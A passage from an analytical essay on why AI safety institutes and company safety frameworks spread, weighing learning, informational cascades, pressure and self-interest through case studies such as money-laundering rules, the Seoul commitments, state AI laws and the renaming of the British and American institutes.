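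Other evidence suggests that policymakers have recently had less interest in results of either kind. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000 a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had done so, which fits learning but also competition and the similar needs of neighbours. Since then the best predictor has been whether the states that have already adopted the policy are controlled by the same party as the state considering it. Their clearest example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. The federal government paid the full cost of the newly insured at first and 90% later, and Republican states had more people who would benefit, yet those states were the slowest to join. When states first adopted Medicaid in the 1960s,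 their politics did not affect the timing.

DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the policies worked. Among those whose effects economists had estimated, party politics had become more important in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies. In the conclusion to a volume of international studies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons judged that fully rational learning demands more information and better inference than governments can manage in practice, and found much stronger support for competition and emulation. They noted that cause and effect can be unclear even for policies that economists largely agree on, such as privatisation. Cause and effect are far less clear for AI safety institutes.

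These studies show that governments sometimes copy what works. The evidence is clearest where success is easy to measure and the results favor a policy the government wouldn't have adopted anyway. The studies don't show that governments routinely learn this way, so supporters of the learning explanation need to explain how copying could be sensible when adopters have no results to consult.

### How a line of sensible copiers can go wrong

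Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described information cascades, in which people who care only about making the right choice end up copying those who chose before them and ignoring their own information.

Suppose the restaurant owners in a town decide one after another whether to adopt the hygiene checklist. The checklist is worth the trouble either for all of them or for none, and at the start the two are equally likely. Each owner has privately consulted a different chef, and chefs are right about such things 70% of the time. Owners can see what earlier owners decided, but not what the chefs told them. An owner who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

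The first owner has only a chef's opinion to go on, and follows it. The second owner can work out that opinion from the first owner's decision. If the second owner's chef agrees, the second owner makes the same choice. If the chefs disagree, their opinions cancel out and the second owner tosses the coin.

If the checklist is worth having, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that both chefs recommend it, in which case both owners adopt it. There is also a 21% chance that only the first chef recommends it, and in half of those cases the coin leads the second owner to adopt it too. That adds 10.5%, so both owners adopt it 59.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, both refuse it 19.5% of the time (9% plus 10.5%), and they split in the remaining 21%. If the checklist is useless, both adopt it 19.5% of the time and both refuse it 59.5% of the time.

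| Decisions of the first two owners | If the checklist is worth having | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| Both refuse | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| They differ | 21% | 21% |

Suppose the first two owners adopted the checklist, but the third owner's chef advises against it. A chef gives that advice 30% of the time if the checklist is good and 70% of the time if it is bad. Multiplying these rates by the weights from the first two adoptions gives 0.595 × 0.3, or 0.179, for a good checklist and 0.195 × 0.7, or 0.137, for a bad one. The checklist is therefore 57% likely to be worth having, so the third owner should adopt it despite the chef's advice.

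The fourth owner sees three adoptions, but knows that the third owner would have adopted the checklist whatever the chef said. The fourth owner therefore learns nothing from the third adoption, faces the same calculation as the third owner, and makes the same choice, as does everyone after. Two refusals at the start would have begun a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two owners differ, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

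Each pair of owners has a 21% chance of cancelling out, so the chance that ten owners pass without a cascade is about one in 2,500. Nearly every line ends in a cascade. The first pair agrees in 79% of cases and agrees on the right choice in 59.5%, so a cascade has a 75.3% chance of settling on the right choice and a 24.7% chance of settling on the wrong one.

A line of a hundred adopters is no better evidence than a line of two, and only slightly better than the opinion of one chef, who would have been right 70% of the time. Someone who mistook ten adopters for ten separate judgements would put the odds in favour of the checklist at more than 4,000 to one, when they are about three to one. Three owners who told one another what their chefs had said and followed the majority would be right 78% of the time, which is better than a line of any length, and nine would be right 90% of the time.

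Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that copying can be entirely rational, even for people who place no value on conforming. Those who come later lose out, because copying doesn't reveal what the copier knew. Neill distinguishes these informational cascades from reputational ones, in which people follow others for the sake of their own standing. He gives Anderson and Holt's 1997 laboratory experiments as a clear case of the first kind. Their subjects took turns guessing which urn a ball had come from, so there was a right answer and they had good reason to want it.

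From outside, a town in a cascade looks the same as a town where owners put up checklists to please customers, until new information arrives. Conformity that people enforce, or enjoy for its own sake, becomes harder to change as more people join, but a cascade stays fragile however long it gets, because it rests on the opinions of the first few people and rational followers know this.

Suppose the whole town has adopted a useless checklist, and the local paper then publishes a study that finds no benefit. If such studies are right 80% of the time, the chance that the checklist works falls from 75% to 43%, and the next owner with nothing else to go on should refuse it. A study only as reliable as one chef would lower the chance to 57%. But after that weaker study, an owner whose own chef also advised against the checklist would put the chance at 36% and refuse, so private opinions would again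 affect owners' decisions. Publishing results, even from fairly unreliable studies, can therefore correct a mistake that any number of further adoptions would have left in place.

If the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes had decided one at a time, each seeing only the others' decisions, the last eight memberships would be almost no evidence of whether institutes work. Real governments differ from the restaurant owners in several ways, some of which make their decisions better evidence and others worse. The first adopter may have known much more than the rest. If the first chef were right 90% of the time, the second owner should follow, and everyone in the line would then be right 90% of the time. A government that believed British officials understood advanced AI better than its own would have had a good reason to copy them. Governments also talk to one another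 and publish reports, so they can share what they know as well as what they decide.

However, the model assumes that each owner asked a different chef. If ten governments took advice from the same few experts, even the first two decisions would be weaker evidence than they seem. A later adopter could also copy a decision that was right for the United States but wrong for its own circumstances.

### Acting before there is evidence

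The first adopter of any policy, in AI or elsewhere, still cannot learn from anybody else's results. Shipan and Volden, in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021), describe how American states responded to the coronavirus in March 2020. Most experts supported stay-at-home orders, but the case for them was theoretical. States had little evidence of how well the orders would work, what form they should take or what they would cost the economy, and no time to wait for another state's results. California issued the first order, and 38 states had followed by 2 April, a little more than two weeks later.

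Rules on face masks spread differently. A few states introduced them in April, and Ohio soon withdrew its rule when the public objected. Evidence then built up, including one estimate that the rules in fifteen states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases by the middle of May. Several governors who had opposed such rules changed their minds, including, in part, Greg Abbott of Texas, and by August most states had a mask rule. Shipan and Volden treat this slower spread as an example of learning. But case numbers had also risen sharply, and senior Republicans had begun to speak in favour of masks.

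The two episodes suggest how someone could defend the early AI safety institutions. With most technologies, society can wait for something to go wrong and then make rules. Some harms, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help, would be too severe for that approach. Evidence about how well an institute works also can't exist until somebody founds one, so if every government waited for it, none would ever found one. An institute costs little compared with such harms, and a government can change or close it. It is therefore reasonable to found one on the basis of theory and analogy, and to treat the first version as an experiment that its founders expect to revise.

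If a catastrophe would cost £100 billion, an institute that costs £100 million pays for itself by reducing the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. Few people could be confident that a competent team of testers would achieve less than that. But the same calculation would justify almost any measure with a small chance of helping, and it can't show that an institute is a better use of the money than, say, stronger defences against disease. The argument therefore supports doing something early much more strongly than it supports any particular form of action.

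The case for learning also depends on somebody collecting the institutes' results and acting on them. Since catastrophes are too rare to learn from, an institute has to use more immediate results: whether its tests predicted how a model behaved after its public release, whether outsiders found a danger it had missed, and whether a developer changed a decision after reading its findings. An institute that wanted to learn would make an effort to record these results and say beforehand what it would count as failure. It would also publish disappointing results as readily as good ones, since other governments can't learn from findings they never see.

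Critics can reply that provisional bodies rarely stay provisional. Once people take a structure for granted, as Tolbert and Zucker described, few remember that it began as a guess. An institute may also reassure the public and delay stronger measures. These are reasons to set a review date when founding an institute, but they don't show that governments were wrong to found one in 2023, when the alternative was to have no public body able to test the models.

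The defence fits the first institutes better than the later ones. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis described a state that tries new policies as a laboratory, and DellaVigna and Kim begin from that picture, in which other states wait and follow if the results are good. Laboratories are useful because they try different things, and if ten governments founded the same institute in the same year, they would find it hard to discover which features mattered. If early adopters were experimenting, they should have welcomed variety, and governments may learn the most from the institutes that differ most from the British model, such as those of the EU and Singapore.

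### What learning should look like in AI

Based on the general research, learning should lead adopters to revise their policies in response to findings, as well as drop what fails. Anthropic has reviewed and rewritten its own policy several times, and the institutes have tested models jointly and compared methods, which is consistent with the learning explanation. But a company can also revise a policy to suit its business or its critics. A revision counts as learning if the people who made it can point to the result that prompted it and would have left the text alone had the result been different.

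Governments that learn from evidence should also respond to bad results. If a respected institute published evidence that its tests had missed something serious, other governments should change their own tests, and some that were planning an institute should reconsider. If none of them did, that would be strong evidence against learning. So far, governments setting up institutes have had few results, good or bad, to respond to.

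If governments are learning, they should also borrow from whoever did a thing well, regardless of prestige. A government might take its testing software from Britain and its legal arrangements from Singapore. Borrowing only from its closest ally would look more like emulation. Better-staffed governments should show more signs of learning than small ones, as the larger American cities did.

Germany's delay in announcing its institute is, on its own, weak evidence for learning. Under the two-year test that Shipan and Volden applied to smoking rules, a simple wish to resemble the British should have faded by then, if governments behave like American cities. But governments move slowly, and summits renew the pressure on them.

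### Learning or professional habit?

Much of what AI safety institutions adopt from one another spreads through a shared community of researchers. The people who write frameworks, staff institutes and advise ministers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers. When this community recommends a practice and a government adopts it, the adoption could be explained as either imitation or learning from evidence.

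Someone who favours learning would say that knowledge normally spreads this way. A minister can't evaluate a test for dangerous biological knowledge, so it is sensible to rely on people who can. Those people have seen which tests broke down and which could be repeated, and they take that experience with them when they join a new institute. In the terms of the cascade, members of an expert community can compare what their chefs said instead of guessing at it from one another's decisions, as the nine owners did who were right 90% of the time. On this view, experts agree as a result of learning, as do engineers who all design bridges to carry several times the expected load.

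Someone who favours normative pressure as the explanation would answer that professionals also share beliefs they have never tested, which they learned from the same teachers and pass on as the mark of a competent person. Their community decides which problems are serious and what counts as evidence, so it may find support for its methods in whatever it examines. If its members all formed their views from the same few sources, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, however many of them there are.

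The same experts can be both learning from evidence and responding to normative pressure. Gilardi's three policymakers all learned correctly from the same results and still disagreed, because they had started with different beliefs. A community whose members start with the same beliefs will learn together, and will be slow to abandon a shared mistake even if every member reasons well. Learning and normative pressure can be distinguished by how experts respond to bad news. Experts who are learning should drop a favoured test when it fails to predict how models behave, and a colleague who reports the failure should gain standing. Under normative pressure, they would keep recommending the test because it is what a proper institute does, and the colleague would receive fewer invitations.

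METR's comparisons of safety frameworks show how hard it can be to tell learning from imitation. They record what each company has promised, so a company that uses them to write its own framework learns a lot about what others decided and little about how the promises turned out. It is in the same position as the restaurant owners in the cascade, even though experts made the comparisons. METR also tests models, and the results could change its advice in a way that a list of adopters would not. To find out whether test results or other companies' choices shaped a given framework, a researcher would have to ask the people who wrote it what they had read, and whether any of that reading could have persuaded them to leave an element out.

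## The case that they spread through pressure and self-interest

If asked what prompted it, the people who wrote a safety framework might point to a promise with a deadline. If adopters are mainly responding to demands or protecting their interests, a policy can spread to most of the world without anybody knowing whether it works, because each adopter only compares what it would lose by adopting the policy with what it would lose by refusing.

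### How money-laundering rules reached 170 countries

Money laundering means disguising where the proceeds of crime came from. In the mid-1980s hardly any country treated it as a separate crime. By 2008, when the political scientist J. C. Sharman published *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion*, more than 170 countries had adopted much the same rules. They had made laundering a crime, required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and set up agencies to receive the reports.

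The pressure came from a small group of rich countries. In 1989 the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force, which wrote forty recommendations in 1990. The task force had no legal authority over countries outside it, but in June 2000 it published a list of fifteen countries and territories, including Nauru and Russia, that it considered uncooperative. Its members told their banks to take special care with business from those places. The task force added eight more names in 2001, and by October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough to come off the list.

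Sharman found that the pressure reached poorer countries in three ways. The blacklist coerced them, mostly by frightening foreign banks and investors, so the task force seldom had to call for formal sanctions. Countries that depended on foreign money also competed for a clean reputation. And officials who went to international meetings came to see the rules as a normal part of government. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank added to the pressure when they began checking for the rules in their reviews of financial systems.

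Nobody could have shown in 1990 that the recommendations worked, and for the next two decades few people checked. Assessors mainly looked at whether a country had the right laws and agencies, and the task force did not grade effectiveness separately until 2013. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities were seizing less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. Sharman tested the rules by asking agents around the world to sell him an anonymous company. Agents in the United States and Britain were more willing to sell him one than agents in the small island states that rich countries had pressed to reform.

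In *The Money Laundry* (2011), Sharman concluded that the policy had spread because it had become "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have", a passage that WealthBriefing quoted in its review. This sounds like the legitimacy explanation, and the precedent supports both that explanation and the one based on pressure, but the order of events helps separate them. Rich governments first penalized refusal, and the rules became a mark of respectable government as more countries complied. A small state that feared losing its links to foreign banks had enough reason to comply even if it didn't admire the rules.

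Nobody keeps a blacklist of countries without an AI safety institute or companies without a safety framework, so any pressure that spread these institutions must have been milder than that.

### Self-regulation to head off a law

Companies can also act before anyone demands it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves so that the public will not find it worthwhile to campaign for a law.

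Suppose that poor hygiene in a town's restaurants costs customers £100,000 a year. A strict law would reduce the harm to £20,000 and cost the restaurants £60,000. Customers would have to spend £30,000 campaigning for the law, but they would do it because the law would save them £80,000. If the restaurants first adopt a checklist that costs them £20,000 and reduces the harm to £45,000, the law would save customers only another £25,000. That is less than the cost of the campaign, so customers don't campaign, and the restaurants spend £40,000 less than they would have under the law.

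The customers are better off too. With the law, they would have borne £20,000 of harm and £30,000 in campaign costs, a total of £50,000, compared with £45,000 under the checklist. In the model, companies deter a campaign by reducing harm enough that the law is no longer worth fighting for. How much they have to reduce it depends on how easily their opponents can organise. If the campaign cost £70,000, the restaurants would only have to bring the harm down to just under £90,000.

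Customers gain this benefit only if they know what the checklist achieves. If it had no effect but customers believed it had cut the harm to £45,000, they would still drop the campaign, and would lose £100,000 a year instead of £50,000.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign of the threat of regulation. Where the threat grew, companies reduced their releases. Self-interest can therefore produce real improvements. The measure is indirect, however, because a place where more people join conservation groups may also have more customers and employees who prefer clean companies. Factories also had to report their toxic releases publicly, so campaigners could see whether releases had fallen. Outsiders have no comparable record of the harm that a safety framework prevents, so an AI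 company may be able to head off a law with smaller improvements.

Companies have other selfish reasons to regulate themselves. Innes and Sam (2008) list several from research on pollution, including avoiding lawsuits and boycotts, attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging tighter standards that cost rivals more. A company that already meets a standard can gain from a law that applies it to everyone. Because self-interest can explain both resisting regulation and asking for it, that explanation needs support from details such as when a company acted and which laws it backed.

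### From a request to a promise

In AI, the demands grew firmer in stages. Britain announced in June 2023 that it would host a safety summit, and in July seven leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British government began formal talks with companies and other countries on 4 September, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One of the government's five objectives for the summit was to settle what individual organisations should do to make advanced AI safer.

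Later that month Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. By 27 October, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published theirs, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's accompanying *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) also lists a policy from Inflection, a smaller American developer.

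The government asked about nine areas. The first was responsible capability scaling, which meant deciding in advance which dangerous capabilities would make a company add safeguards, slow down or stop. Anthropic had just adopted such a policy, so the government was in effect asking the other companies how they handled something Anthropic had already written down. The government's own guidance appeared a month after Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, later evaluated the policy against that guidance.

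The experts behind the idea were also close to the government that adopted it. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, now called METR, which was then part of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the centre, sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. For the companies, the request was government pressure, but the government may have been following professional advice.

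The request carried no penalty, and the government called its guidance a point of reference, not policy it would enforce. Most companies described their existing practices in response. At the Bletchley summit, four developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

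The British and South Korean governments then obtained a more specific promise. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025 (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed days before that summit opened (MLex, 2025).

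### Who kept the Seoul promise

METR's list shows which of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

| First publication | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
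| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in the month of the deadline. This is the best evidence in the AI record that pressure caused a safety practice to spread. If companies had adopted frameworks because results showed that they worked, so many would have had no reason to do it in the same month. Concern for legitimacy could also explain the timing, since a company would not want to arrive at the Paris summit having broken a public promise. Even so, governments had written the promise and set the deadline.

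The pressure was weaker than in the campaign against money laundering. All 23 places on that campaign's blacklist changed their laws. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories missed the deadline and still had no framework ten months later, and no government penalised them.

Compliance also varied by country. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones did. Chinese companies answer mainly to Beijing, and British or Korean ministers have little power over them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found no published framework at Alibaba or DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul. The French company Mistral doesn't fit this pattern, since it had signed and works under European law.

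Some companies published a document without doing all they had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories against the text of the commitments. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the group found that six had met them fully, four partly and six inadequately or not at all. Meta and xAI had both published something but had not kept every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company responding only to pressure would behave like this if it expected outsiders to check that a document existed but not what was in it.

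### When the promise became law

California was the first American state to turn the promise into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed their report, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower than SB 1047. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework and to review it every year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general enforces the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation (Tech.co, *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*).

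New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, making Illinois the first state to do so (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

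In Europe the duty comes through a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must adopt a framework with measurable levels of risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign still has to show that it meets the act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances. This could explain how Mistral signed the code without publishing a full framework.

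These laws cannot explain how frameworks spread, because they came too late and cover too few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five named companies already had a framework, so the law could make them keep or change it but could not have led them to adopt one. The laws do seem to have affected the content, since the Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached.

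The evidence only partly supports the theory that companies adopted voluntary frameworks to forestall regulation. California passed a law despite the frameworks, but it was milder than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and mostly required large companies to do what they had already promised. The frameworks may have made mild regulation look sufficient. But SB 1047 might have failed even if the frameworks had not existed, because Newsom's stated objection was that it regulated only the largest models, and companies had also lobbied against it.

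The companies' later behaviour also supports this case. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. A self-interested company would do this once a promise began to hurt its business and nobody could enforce it. But a company might also have concluded in good faith that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. That would be a kind of learning, though more from argument than from results.

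### The framework that came before the demand

The obvious objection is that Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments and more than two years before California's law took effect. Donelan made her request that same month, but Anthropic could hardly have written the policy in response. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive said he had spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months and a co-founder had spent half of theirs, so the work must have started by about mid-June.

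One reply is that companies expected the demand. Britain had announced its summit by mid-June, and Anthropic made its commitments to the White House while it was drafting its policy. Anthropic (2023) noted that its standards for its models at the time overlapped substantially with those commitments, and hoped that the policy would give policymakers useful inspiration. Amodei called such policies a "prototype" for regulation. A company that expects regulation can gain by writing its own rules first, because regulators may adopt rules it already follows.

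The evidence for this reply is circumstantial. It would be stronger if Anthropic had given a government's wishes as its reason, but its account is ambiguous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British request, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies and said it would like every leading developer to adopt one. It then wrote that "this" had motivated its own policy, which could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's wish. In the next sentence it described itself as adopting the policy "unilaterally".

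The content of the policy also counts against a purely defensive motive. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, which no government had required. Amodei told the summit that company policies were not a substitute for regulation, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A company that mainly wanted to avoid a law would be unlikely to endorse one, but a company that wanted its rivals to face the same restrictions might well do so, as might one that sincerely believed in the rules. Anthropic did not see commercial advantage and sincerity as opposites, since it hoped for a "race to the top" in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems.

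Pressure therefore explains the later frameworks well but the first one poorly. A few experts proposed this kind of framework, one company adopted it, and governments then used their influence to get the others to do the same. One exception among the later companies is Magic, which published its framework in 2024, months before signing the commitments.

### Pressure on governments

There is less evidence that pressure spread the institutes. The governments that signed the Seoul statement said they intended to support institutes, but they set no deadline for this, although they gave companies one. No government is known to have threatened another for lacking an institute. A country may still have founded one out of self-interest, to gain a seat in the international network or to learn early about models built abroad.

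Voters may also have wanted an AI safety institute. When the British government announced its institute, it published a survey in which 62% of British respondents supported a government-backed body to test powerful AI. In seven of the nine countries surveyed, people most often chose an AI safety institute as the body they would trust with overall responsibility for safe AI. The government had good reason to publish these results while promoting its new institute, so the survey is weak evidence of how much voters cared, but it suggests that ministers could expect some political benefit.

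Ethics boards fit the forestalling theory better in principle. Critics have long accused companies of "ethics washing", or using such boards to make regulation look unnecessary.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what should follow from each explanation, for institutes, frameworks and ethics boards alike.

| | Legitimacy | Learning | Pressure and self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
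| **Timing** | Adoption speeds up as the form becomes common, and local need matters less and less. | Adoption rises after good results appear, and some organisations wait for them. | Adoptions cluster around deadlines, summits and expected laws. |
| **Who is copied** | Prestigious organisations, or those most like the adopter. | Whoever achieved the best results, whatever their prestige. | Nobody in particular, since adopters follow the wording of the demand or whatever version suits their interests. |
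| **Adaptation to local needs** | Little among late adopters, who keep close to the standard version. | A good deal, because adopters keep what suits their circumstances. | Enough to satisfy whoever is checking, at the lowest cost to the adopter. |
| **Implementation by late adopters** | Weaker than among early adopters, who had a problem to solve. | As good or better, because they can avoid earlier mistakes. | Thorough where someone checks and can impose a penalty, thin elsewhere. |
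| **Response to bad results** | Little change until the form stops bringing approval. | Adopters revise the form or drop it. | Little change while the demand lasts, and retreat once it weakens or compliance becomes costly. |

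## What the AI safety institutes copied and what they achieve

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on the AI safety institutes. Neither scholars of diffusion nor scholars of translation, who assume that adopters change a model as they import it, seem to have published a study of the institutes. Araujo and colleagues found the institutes' emergence interesting but left its causes outside the scope of their brief. Still, the public record of foundings, budgets, name changes and test results is detailed enough to provide evidence against some explanations.

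### The British model and its relatives

The British institute inherited its researchers and a large budget from the taskforce it grew out of. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave and write that the British preparations for the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three.

The first wave of institutes shared a central activity, testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also shared three supporting functions: research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly practical work on how to test models well. The standards were guidelines, which companies in Japan and the United States did not have to follow. For cooperation, the institutes brought governments, companies and scientists together, and having the standing of a state behind them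 helped.

European officials began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, and opened the EU AI Office in early 2024. Because the EU decided at least partly outside the information cascade, its choice is better evidence than most of the others that governments need people who can examine these models.

The table starts from the survey by Araujo and colleagues and adds later figures, mainly from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* by NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

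| Institute | Founded | Parent body | Money and staff | Legal power over companies | Tests models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers in 2024; another £120 million in October 2026 | None | Yes |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year; around a dozen staff in 2024 | None | Yes, more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
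| EU (AI Office) | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Unclear in 2024 | None | Yes |
| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | Institute since May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | $37 million in 2022, before it became an institute | None | Mainly research at first |
| Canada | Funding announced April 2024, opened that November | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million | None | Part of its plan from the start |
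| France | January 2025 | National security secretariat and economy ministry | Unclear in 2024 | None | Yes |

Spending on the institutes does not follow local need. Most of the leading developers are American, yet the American body's $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The American budget has not changed since 2024, although the models and the list of things to test them for have both grown.

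Adopters could also join with little effort, without creating a new organization. France, Singapore and Germany built their institutes out of existing bodies. This may be a sensible adaptation of the model or just an easy way to get the label. The test is whether the existing body does anything new afterwards, and for most of these institutes the public record doesn't make this clear.

The Chinese AI Safety Network is the clearest candidate for a label with little substance behind it. Several Chinese organisations launched it, and some observers described it as the country's equivalent of an AI safety institute. In September 2024, Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and an English-language website but no Chinese one. The network's intended audience was therefore presumably foreign. They could not tell whether the projects on the site resulted from the network or were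 work its members would have done anyway. But so little information was available that the network may simply have been new, and it was never a government institute.

### Form and practice

Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, in their study of public organisations in Britain, distinguished compliance from convergence. Organisations comply when they move in the direction that powerful outsiders want, and they converge when they become more alike. Suppose three restaurants check their fridges once, three times and five times a week, and the inspector tells them she expects more checks. A year later they check four, six and eight times. All three have complied, but they have not converged, because the gap between the highest and lowest is still four checks a week.

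Governments have met the expectation that they will have an AI safety institute. In early 2023 no government had a body of this name and purpose, and the international network now has ten members. Whether the institutes have become more alike depends on which feature one measures.

The network's members still differ widely in structure. They include a regulator in Brussels, a research organisation inside a British ministry and a university centre in Singapore. Their work is more alike, since most of them test models or help to develop tests, and they meet to compare methods. This is nearly the reverse of what the legitimacy theory predicts, and of the pattern in American schools, where administration was more uniform than teaching.

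Testing varies a good deal, though. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led the network's first joint exercise, in which members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, for general knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes could have tested the same model in good faith that year and disagreed about it. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The members then produced their first shared guide for outside evaluators.

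Organisations that wanted only the appearance of an institute would have had little reason to look for such differences, because finding them casts doubt on everyone's earlier results. The exercises are therefore some of the better evidence of learning. But they show how to measure a model reliably, not whether measuring it makes anyone safer. Nobody seems to have compared the institutes' day-to-day testing since then, so it is hard to say how much of what they agreed on paper they apply in practice.

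### Changes of name

In 2025 the word "safety" disappeared from the names of the two oldest institutes and of the network that joined them.

Britain was the first to rename its institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The timing and the remark about free speech suggest that the change was political. There was also a technical case for it, since the institute had tested for cyber, chemical and biological dangers from the beginning and the new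 name described that work at least as well as the old one, but the institute could have run the same tests under either name.

The motive was clearer in the United States, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the country's AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. He cited no findings on how well the institute's tests had worked.

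Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the change marked a shift in AI governance from a focus on long-term risk and public accountability to a focus on innovation, speed and global competition. The new instructions partly support this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick told the centre to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation and to look for malign influence in the AI of foreign adversaries.

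Yet its instructions were also to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are almost exactly the dangers the first wave tested for in 2024, under a government with very different views on regulation. The centre also stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisory committee that month. The new government changed the purpose of the findings but kept most of the testing.

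A project with the company Scale AI continued even as the institute changed its name twice. Their discussions began soon after the institute was founded, and they announced a partnership in February 2025. Their first product appeared in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

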